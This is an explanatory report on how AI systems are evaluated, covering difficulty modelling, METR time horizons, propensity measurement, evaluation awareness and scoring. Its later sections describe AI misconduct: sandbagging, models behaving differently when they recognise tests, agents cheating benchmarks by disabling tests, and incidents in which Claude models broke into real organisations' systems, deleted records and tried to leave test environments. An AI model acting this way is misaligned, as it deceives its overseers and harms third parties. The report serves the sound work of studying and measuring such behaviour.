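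The difficulty estimates are arguably more useful than the narrower margins. NIST reports that on GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Humans and models may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for humans. Either way, a tester who wants a range of difficulty shouldn't rely on the writers' labels.

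The method also separates two kinds of variation that an average hides. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are valid. Results varied more from question to question on the table task, and more between attempts at the same question on the argument task. A user could work around the failures on tables by learning which questions cause trouble, whereas asking several times would help more with the arguments.

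### Annotating what each item demands

Difficulty estimates based on results describe how a particular group of models performed, but don't show why an item was hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) instead rates the items themselves. Its collection, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), takes items from existing public benchmarks. A language model used a rubric to rate each item on each of 18 scales, which cover kinds of reasoning and knowledge. A level of 0 means that the item makes negligible demands of that kind, and higher levels mean greater demands.

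The first version, described by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks and 20 benchmarks, with 289,944 ratings in total. A tester runs a system on the collection and finds the level on each scale at which it begins to fail. The result is a profile rather than a single score. If the airline's assistant handled reasoning demands up to level 4 but knowledge demands only up to level 2, giving it access to the fare manual would help more than switching to a model that reasons for longer. The ratings can also show that a benchmark doesn't test what its name suggests, for example if a "reasoning" test mostly demands specialist knowledge.

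Zhou and colleagues checked the model's ratings against human raters and used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds. How well the ratings predict success is less settled. In their experiment on guessing, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that predictions based on such demand levels were useful but far from precise. However, they deliberately varied how cautious the models were, which demand levels can't capture.

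The scales don't distinguish between items at the highest level, 5+, which includes everything beyond the hardest example in the rubric. Two items at this level may therefore differ greatly in difficulty. A system that passes most items at this level is above 5, but the scale can't show how far above. Zhou and colleagues expect the collection to grow with harder items, but these would help only if the rubric also gained new levels to distinguish them.

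### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it has an even chance of success. This is different from how long the system can work unaided, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

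METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure used for most of 2026. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each of them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then chooses a scaffold for the AI system on a small development set, and runs the system six times on each task in a separate test set. Human reviewers check runs that look like cheating. The formula for success resembles the two-parameter model:

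P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the system's 50% time horizon. Their logarithms take the places of difficulty and ability, respectively. The slope β belongs to the system rather than to the item. The formula also gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about 1 hour 11 minutes for a system with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. The 80% figure is therefore more useful to anyone who needs reliable work.

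A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

#### Results in 2026

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but this was soon not enough. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best system would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and now thought this much too low. The newsletter Understanding AI attributes the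 wide interval to a shortage of tasks that the model failed, which is the problem of unlimited θ in practice. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Some of the rise since March may come from the change of tasks, but METR could only measure these models with a larger collection of tasks.

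The update also included work that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore describes performance on well-specified tasks with checkable results. The International Network warns that automating scoring can push testers towards tasks a machine can score, and METR's main collection is deliberately limited to such tasks.

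#### How far to trust a horizon

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

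The 29% of tasks with no valid measured human time use an expert's estimate instead. The measured times are also rough. In a March note on its own modelling, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One correction for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

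The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. When METR's analyst changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it towards longer tasks. The estimate fell even though the results improved, which shows that the formula doesn't fit well. The choice of tasks had a larger effect. Leaving out the publicly available ones cut the same model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and almost all of that drop came from a few research-engineering tasks at which the model was especially good.

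The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the results, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

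Forecasts that apply the horizon to ordinary work call for more caution than the measurements themselves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This is a criticism of the extrapolation more than of METR, which warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work and that its 2-hour tasks would take a newcomer, not an experienced employee, 2 hours.

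### Deliberate underperformance

All these methods assume that the system is trying. A system might instead fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging. It might do this because of its instructions or training, or because it detects that it is being tested. This matters most for claims that a system cannot do something dangerous.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much deliberate failure could weaken such a claim. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a system has a capability or lacks it, and that a capable system that tried would pass the test 90% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the system has the capability drops from 50% to 9%. If there is also a 20% chance that a capable system would fail on purpose, the probability drops only to 22%. Repeating the test many times can remove the effect of bad luck, but if the system keeps failing, the probability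 settles at about 17%, because it could be failing on purpose every time. The possibility of deliberate failure doesn't weaken the evidence from a genuine success, since a system can't display an ability it lacks.

Testers therefore need other evidence. Before GPT-5's release, METR used an AI to review the model's written reasoning, according to METR's *Progress Report June–August 2025* (2025). The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. It also caught many cases of cheating, so it could detect at least some misconduct. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

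Both kinds of evidence have gaps, because the checklist depends on what the developer knows and is willing to disclose, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour. The International Network cautions that a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem.

The pattern of results can also suggest that a system is holding back. If ability is the limit, success should decline as items get harder, so a system that passes hard items and fails easy ones of the same kind deserves a closer look. The cause may be harmless, since models in METR's data sometimes fail very easy tasks. A system that could judge difficulty well might also fake a convincing decline. Testers who find no sign of underperformance can report that they looked for it, but they can claim only that the system did not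 show the capability under the elicitation they describe.

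## Measuring behaviour

A capability test measures the best a system can do, so testers may try many prompts to find it. The same search would distort the result of a behaviour test. An airline that wants to know how its assistant treats ordinary passengers needs a rate, such as "promised a forbidden refund in 3% of conversations".

### From situations to a rate

In most behaviour tests, the testers name a behaviour, build a set of situations in which it could occur, run the system through them, have a judge mark each outcome, and report how often the behaviour occurred.

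The behaviour needs a careful definition. The airline has to decide whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" counts as promising a refund. It also has to decide whether to count replies or conversations, because the same assistant will have a different rate for each. If each reply has a 1% chance of containing a forbidden promise, a conversation of 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

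The situations need a control, a version without the feature that is supposed to trigger the behaviour. In an experiment in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65% of runs after coming across a document about surveillance. When the researchers replaced the surveillance content with something mundane, the rate fell to zero. This shows that the model was reacting to the surveillance content, but not how often it would blow the whistle in other circumstances. Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, never did so even in the original scenario.

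Some tests ask the system what it would do in a situation instead of putting it in one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues consider this a weakness of current practice because the answer has no consequences. An assistant may say it would never promise a forbidden refund and then promise one to a crying passenger.

The judge's mistakes also shift the measured rate, though testers can correct for them if they know how often the judge errs. When a behaviour is rare, finding no cases of it means little unless testers ran many trials.

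### How the mix of situations changes the rate

Suppose assistant A promises forbidden refunds in 20% of high-pressure conversations, where the passenger pleads or threatens, and in 1% of all others. If a fraction w of the test conversations are high-pressure, the test will report

rate = w × 20% + (1 − w) × 1%

With 40% high-pressure conversations the result is 8.6%, and with 5% it is about 2%. The assistant is the same in both tests.

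The mix can also change which of two assistants looks better. Assistant B gives in less often under pressure (10%) but more often without it (4%).

| High-pressure share of the test | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| 5% | about 2% | 4.3% |

The ranking changes when high-pressure conversations make up about 23% of the test. A buyer who sees only the overall rates can't tell which assistant suits a quiet helpdesk and which suits a complaints line.

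The simplest remedy is to report a separate rate for each kind of situation. The airline can then weight the rates by its own traffic. If 3% of its real conversations are high-pressure, it should expect assistant A to make forbidden promises in about 1.6% of all its conversations. The estimate could go out of date quickly, because passengers who learn that the assistant gives in will press harder.

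Red-team tests deliberately use an extreme mix of situations. Voudouris and colleagues object that these tests sample a tiny region of possible situations, which testers chose because they expected trouble there. A failure found this way proves that the system can behave badly in at least one situation, but a buyer can't tell from it whether that situation is rare or will come up every week.

### Giving each situation a band

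Adding more kinds of situation to a table soon becomes unmanageable. Capability tests deal with the same problem by giving each item a difficulty. The statistical model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gives it an ideal band instead, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and θ stands for the system's own propensity level. The model is called bilogistic because it multiplies two logistic curves, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper:

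P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

- P is the probability of success, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function from the two-parameter model.
- r is half the width of the band.
- a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 sets how steep the two curves are. It is close to the item's ordinary discrimination, a, for wide bands and larger for narrow ones.
- Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band.

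With these adjustments, the probability at either limit stays close to one half for most bands. This is similar to the capability model, where the probability is exactly one half when ability equals difficulty.

One of the paper's examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the right answer. Here θ is risk aversion, on a scale where −3 is reckless and +3 is extremely cautious. The item's band runs from −3 to 1. A very reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500, and a rather cautious one takes the certain $10.

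With a = 1, the half-width r is 2, a′ is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and the divisor is about 0.93.

| θ | Rising curve | Falling curve | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.839 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.161 | 0.17 |

The curve is symmetrical around −1, so a system at −4 would also succeed about 17% of the time, but for the opposite reason.

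Testers find a system's level, θ, by running it on many items with different bands and choosing the value that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. The method's main advantage over a rate is that, in principle, the estimate doesn't depend on the mix of items, though in practice it does depend on whether the bands are right.

#### Experiments with the model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote roughly 250 three-option questions for each of four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They kept the questions easy so that wrong answers would mostly reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Twelve models answered them without special instructions and with seven system prompts that pushed the model towards levels of the propensity from −3 to +3.

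The estimated levels mostly followed the prompts, as they should. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the two was at least 0.9. Most of the exceptions were for introversion, where only 4 of the 12 models reached that figure. These results show that the scale detects changes in behaviour. They are weaker evidence that it measures a model's natural tendencies, since a prompt to avoid risk probably describes much the same conduct as the questions are designed to detect.

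Without instructions, the models differed considerably in risk aversion. GPT-4o scored −1.34, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.10. If those levels are right, the formula gives them success rates of 99%, 63% and 49% on the gamble above. The method can fail at the ends of the scale. When a prompt pushed OpenAI's o1 towards extreme reluctance to answer, the estimate was −13.68 with a margin of error of 393, which is too large for the estimate to be informative.

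In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the bands help predict results on six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams, that were not written with propensities in mind. They trained a classifier on five benchmarks at a time to predict which questions in the sixth a model would get right. Rating the questions for propensities as well as capability demands improved the predictions for 10 of 12 models. The average gain was small, as mentioned earlier, but is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0068). Because the added information was ratings of the questions, the gain supports the bands more directly than it supports the levels assigned to the models.

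### The 28-propensity battery

Four propensities, one of them a colour preference, cover little of what a buyer or regulator cares about. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides materials for measuring 28. The list comes mostly from human psychology and includes risk aversion, need for power, the "Big Five" personality traits, cooperativeness, Machiavellianism and ten values such as tradition and security. Experts wrote a rubric for each propensity describing seven levels, from −3 to +3, and GPT-4o then wrote a total of 8,376 multiple-choice items.

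GPT-4o stored an intended band with each item. To check these bands, the researchers had a second model, GPT-5.1, infer the band independently from the rubric and the finished item. The two bands were identical for 30.5% of the items, and both limits were within one level of the intended ones for 83.2%.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a rater who ignored the items and always answered "−2 to 2" would be within one level 67% of the time. GPT-4o used only six bands, in equal numbers: −3 to 0, −3 to 1, −3 to 2, −2 to 3, −1 to 3 and 0 to 3. That answer is within one level of four of them. The exact matches are better evidence that GPT-5.1 extracted something from the items, because no fixed answer could be exactly right more than 17% of the time. The rate of exact matches varied widely by topic, from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

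Even perfect agreement would show only that two language models read the same rubric in the same way. Romero and colleagues state that there is no ground truth for the bands and that the comparison does not estimate any system's propensity. It leaves several other things unsettled:

- **Whether each item measures only one propensity.** GPT-5.1 rated each item with its own rubric and no other, so an item on need for power might measure competitiveness just as well.
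- **Whether human traits suit AI systems.** People's need for power differs from the value they place on it, but nobody has shown that this holds for a language model.
- **Whether the scores predict conduct.** An assistant's answers to multiple-choice questions about cooperation may say little about how it shares work with other agents over several hours.

None of the six bands has both limits inside the scale, so each item detects either too much of a propensity or too little, and only a set of items can detect both. The battery is a useful source of test material, but it would be premature to publish a system's "psychopathy score" from it.

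### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods rely on the assumption that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. This assumption fails if the system can distinguish a test from use and changes its behaviour accordingly.

Recognising tests can lower or raise an assistant's measured failure rate. Suppose the airline's assistant recognises 60% of test conversations as tests, and makes forbidden promises in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real. If it makes none when it recognises a test, the measured rate will be 2%. If it reasons that nothing is at stake in a test and makes them in 20% of the conversations it recognises, the measured rate will be 14%.

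#### How well models can tell

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), separates two measures of it. Prompted awareness is how well a model can distinguish tests from real use when asked. Unprompted awareness is how often it mentions being tested without being asked. In this report's terms, the first measures a capability and the second a behaviour.

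In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured models' capability to tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models a few yes-or-no questions about where each came from. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, but stronger models have appeared since, so the top score today is probably higher.

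Some of models' ability to recognise evaluations may depend on superficial clues. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on this ability, and the best scored 0.71. On prompts that separated format from purpose, such as ordinary requests written in the style of a benchmark, the best score dropped to 0.62. Some models that had done well fell to chance because they had been recognising the format of a test. Writing test items in the style of real requests would remove that clue.

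Even when the details are convincing, though, a well-informed model could reasonably suspect that it is being tested. The AISI case study points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet.

#### How much it changes results

Nayan and colleagues also measured how often models comply with harmful requests when the prompt describes the situation as real, graded or hypothetical. They gave 35 models 200 requests in several versions.

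| Version of the request | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 18.0% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |

Mentioning a grader and insisting that the situation was real both made the models more cautious, by similar amounts. If models simply behaved better in tests, the two should have had different effects. Perhaps any sentence that raises the stakes makes models more cautious. In a separate experiment, one small model refused outright in 16.5% of cases when the task was described as real and in 10.7% when it was described as hypothetical. Ambiguous answers, rather than compliance, accounted for most of that difference.

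These are averages over small open models, and some individual effects were much larger. Hypothetical wording raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. The experiments also do not directly measure whether models recognise what kind of situation they are in, since the prompts told them.

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a system a memory module. It became 2.55 times as likely to recognise a test, and its safety score rose by 28.2%. This fits the idea that systems behave more safely when they recognise a test, although memory might also have helped the system to behave safely for other reasons.

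*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study, reports the opposite effect, in which recognising a test can make models comply more readily with harmful requests when complying seems to have no real consequences.

Figures that combine how often a model recognises a test with how often it then changes its behaviour are hard to compare across models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 recognised a test and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers attribute DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning, not to a principled refusal to game the test. If they are right, a more capable successor could score higher even if it were no more likely to adjust its responses once it recognised a test.

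#### Why silence proves little

A model's internal states can differ between test prompts and real ones even when its output rarely mentions being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched 3,000 outputs from each of six open models for remarks about being tested, using prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK. The share of outputs with any sign of recognition ranged from 0.17% to 6.1% across the models, and most of those signs were weak. Yet measurements of all six models' internal states could be used to distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance.

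In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to add a certain kind of label to its code more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled its reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. The model still added the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model still added them 65 points more often. An evaluator who finds no mention of testing therefore can't conclude that the system mistook the test for real use.

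Frequent mentions of being tested are more informative, because they suggest that the results may not carry over outside the test. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Other evaluators publish their results with a caveat. UK AISI, for example, found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test.

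### Treating real systems as part of a test

In 2026, evaluators found out what can happen when a model makes the reverse mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the set-up had left them connected. A wider search found a fourth incident. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of what happened:

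| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository; 15 systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Got into a third party's system, and stopped when it recognised that the system was real |
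| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Got into a third party's system after trying repeatedly to abandon the task |

A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. The UK AISI reported a separate incident involving Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that incident had deliberately given the model internet access.

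#### What the models took to be real

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misconduct, largely because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September, it no longer took those statements at face value. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise it as real. MASK similarly compares answers given with and without pressure. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that its actions were reckless.

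The researchers also restarted the models partway through the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, but it treated attacking it as part of the exercise.

| Added to Opus 4.7's transcript | How often it still acted against the company |
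|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A firm instruction from the user not to access it | 0% |

This kind of experiment separates one cause of a behaviour from another. From a single rate of 69%, readers could not have known that Opus 4.7 responded to missing permission but hardly at all to signs that the situation was real.

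#### Recreating the incidents

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to test more models. An automated auditor ran the simulations and looked for ways to provoke misconduct. In one scenario, the model could solve a cybersecurity task only by going outside the permitted systems. In another, it could finish its work only by probing or breaking out of its test environment. A third imitated an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face.

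| Model | Severely harmful act in the cybersecurity task | Tried to leave the test environment | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Each of the three columns would support a different conclusion about Mythos 5.1. It did about as badly as Opus 5 on the first scenario and better on the second, and no model failed the third. An average of the three would again depend on how many runs of each scenario the testers chose to include.

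The rates of 82%, 31% and 33% are also poor estimates of what the models would do in real use. The auditor was trying to elicit misconduct, and nobody knows how often an impossible task with unclear permission comes up in practice. In every run with a severely harmful act, the model believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with its successors is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the gap is large and all the models faced the same kind of provocation.

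### Whether behaviour tests deserve more investment

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misconduct this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave conflicting signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. More behaviour tests might have caught the problem, and some safety researchers argue that the field should shift effort from capability tests to behaviour tests.

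The argument for measuring behaviour rather than capability is mainly about incentives. Capabilities will keep improving whether or not outsiders measure them, and developers already pay for capability tests because better scores help sell products. An outsider who builds another one adds little, and may speed up progress by producing better scaffolds. Behaviours such as flattery are less predictable, because some commercial pressures encourage them and others discourage them. A public ranking could be enough to discourage flattery, since no developer wants its model to be ranked the most flattering. Developers are also unlikely to build tests that expose a conflict between their interests and those of users, for example when a chatbot keeps people talking longer than is good for them.

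The argument depends on developers responding to the results of a test they have a commercial reason to avoid. A developer will respond only if a bad score loses it more money than the behaviour earns, which requires buyers who see the score and care about it. Developers have reported few MASK scores for newer models, which is not encouraging.

Even a developer's own tests may not be precise enough to show which version of a model behaves better. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises in respecting boundaries. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. The difference in test results was within the normal variation between training runs, so a more precise test might have changed the decision.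 The case is a reason both to improve behaviour tests and to be careful about how much they influence decisions.

Publishing scores also creates a risk that a system will behave well in the test and differently elsewhere. A developer that trains against a public behaviour test may unintentionally teach a system to do this. The risk is smaller for capability tests, where success is harder to fake. The more influential the ranking becomes, the more its makers need to keep some test situations private and compare the results with behaviour in real use.

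The case for outside investment in measuring a behaviour is strongest where the behaviour benefits the developer and users can't easily notice it, as with flattery or subtle steering towards expensive products. It is weaker for break-ins, because they embarrass the developer, which gives it a reason to test for them itself. Anthropic, for example, made its recreated incidents a standard part of testing before release.

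## Scoring with and without a reference answer

A rate such as "promised a forbidden refund in 3% of conversations" depends on who or what decided which conversations contained such a promise. Scorers may compare the output with a correct answer or, if they don't have one, judge it against a list of criteria, a rival output or the system's own earlier replies.

| Kind of scoring | The airline's version | Reference answer? |
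|---|---|---|
| Exact match or multiple choice | Which of these four fares allows a free change? | Yes |
| A program that checks the result | Does the database show a seat on a permitted flight? | Yes |
| Rubric | Does the reply apologise, explain the options and avoid jargon? | No |
| Preference between two outputs | Which of two replies would a passenger rather receive? | No |
| No reference | Does the answer stay the same when the passenger rewords the question? | No |

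### Exact match and multiple choice

Comparing answers with a key takes almost no effort, and any two testers will get the same score. Burden and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a system identifies an answer among given options from tasks in which it generates one. Multiple choice is the first kind, so it rewards guessing. If a system picks at random among four options whenever it doesn't know, a score of 70% means it knew only 60% of the answers, since (70 − 25) / 75 = 0.6. Multiple choice also tests recognition, and an assistant that can pick the right fare from a list may still fail to name it unprompted.

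Requiring a free-form answer removes most of the guessing but makes the format matter. An exact-match program marks "2.30 pm" wrong if the key has "14:30". Testers can instead ask a judge whether the two mean the same thing. This still counts as scoring with a reference answer, because the judge only compares the output with the key.

The answer key may contain mistakes. If 5% of its answers are wrong, a system that is always right will score about 95%, and a score of 99% would suggest that the system had access to the key.

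### Programs that check the result

A program that checks the end state can accept any route to it, which suits agents that take many steps. But it checks only what its author thought to include. An assistant that moves a passenger to a permitted flight and accidentally cancels his daughter's seat will pass if the program checks only his booking.

Systems can also pass a check by cheating. The International Network mentions agents that search for a benchmark's answers online, disable failing tests or find solution files left in the test environment. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the environment, and using language models to scan transcripts for cheating. Evaluators should also compare the scanners' findings with human labels. A test with an objective check may therefore still need a judge to decide which passes are legitimate.

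### Rubrics

For the many tasks with no single right answer, a rubric can give credit for each thing a good answer should contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does this for medical advice. It has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from a patient or health professional that the system must answer (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*). Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A grader, usually an AI model, decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available.

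In one example, a clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. A medical assistant's reply got these marks:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says in the first two sentences to call for emergency help | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
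| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of 25, or −12%, which the scoring procedure raises to zero. One opening sentence telling the clinician to call for help would have brought the score to 17 out of 25, or 68%. The rubric counts that omission twice. Doing so is defensible in an emergency, but it shows how much a score depends on the weights.

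Rubrics also tend to reward length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts HealthBench scores by 2.99 points for every 500 characters above or below 2,000. It uses a smaller adjustment for HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinicians' requests.

| Model | HealthBench, unadjusted | Average length (characters) | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench Professional, adjusted |
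|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 64.7 |

Whether GPT-5.5 or Astra scores higher on the original HealthBench depends on the adjustment. OpenAI thinks frontier models are approaching this benchmark's noise ceiling, beyond which scores can't rise much because the grading is inconsistent. It recommends comparing new models on the Professional version, where the order is the same with or without the adjustment.

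The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional. Astra's higher score means that its answers met more of the written criteria, but it is weaker evidence of better medical judgement, since a physician writing to a colleague may lose points by leaving out what the colleague already knows.

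### Preferences between two outputs

People can often tell which of two market analyses is better even if they can't say what a good one must contain. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, uses such comparisons to test models on professional work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs and supplied finished work for them. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's version with the human one without knowing which was which.

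At launch, the experts rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These figures count ties in the model's favour, so a model at 50% loses more comparisons than it wins. If 10% are ties, for example, it wins 40% and loses 50%.

The professional's work is not a reference answer, because a model can beat it. A win doesn't show that the model's work was good enough to use, and a narrow loss counts the same as a disastrous one in the win rate.

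LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, asks the public instead of experts to judge replies. A visitor enters any prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The prompts are varied and always new, but voters may not know the right answer, so a wrong reply can win if it sounds confident and is well presented. Developers can also try several versions of a model and publish the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4.

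#### From votes to ratings

To rank many models, LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, include among the basic models for evaluation data. On the scale that LMArena borrowed from chess, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The curve has the same S-shape as the two-parameter logistic model for capability tests, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty.

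Suppose A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B. Solving the formula for the difference gives

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(640/360) ≈ 100

A model with a 100-point lead therefore wins about 64% of the time. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error on that 64% is about 3 percentage points, so the lead could be from 78 to 123 points. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so the 1501 that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 has to be compared with another model's rating to be informative.

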